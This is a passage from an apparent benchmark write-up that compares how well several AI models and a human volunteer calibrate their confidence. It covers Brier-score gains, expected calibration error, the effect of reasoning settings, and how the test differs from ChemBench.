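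Although the Brier scores are tied, the test-takers differ in how much they gained by varying their confidence from one answer to another. A test-taker with accuracy p would score p(1 − p) by always stating p as its confidence, so its gain is p(1 − p) minus its actual score. Gemini's p(1 − p) is lower, which means it gained less.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy | Gain |
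|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

By this calculation, Claude's confidence was about twice as informative as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, and the volunteer's was more informative than either. More accurate test-takers have less room for improvement, but dividing each gain by the figure in the column before it gives the same order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, would have done far better to state 55% every time. Its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence, much like the flat lines on ChemBench.

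Calibration can also differ between models that are equally accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting both got about 75% right, but Claude's expected calibration error was 0.141 and GPT-5's was 0.078. A high ChemBench score is therefore little evidence that a new model's confidence is better calibrated than GPT-4's.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting. It was 0.121 at the high setting, but the difference between the last two could easily be noise. The improvement with more reasoning agrees with the lifespan test, where reasoning models had smaller calibration errors.

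None of the 200 questions was about chemistry, and judging confidence may have been easier on them than on ChemBench. A quarter of them could only be answered by guessing, and most models stated a confidence of about 25% on these. The mathematics questions were easy for nearly all the models. A model can therefore get a good Brier score partly by distinguishing these kinds of question. ChemBench offers fewer such clues. For example, a question about hazard pictograms looks much the same whether or not the model can recall the substance's label.
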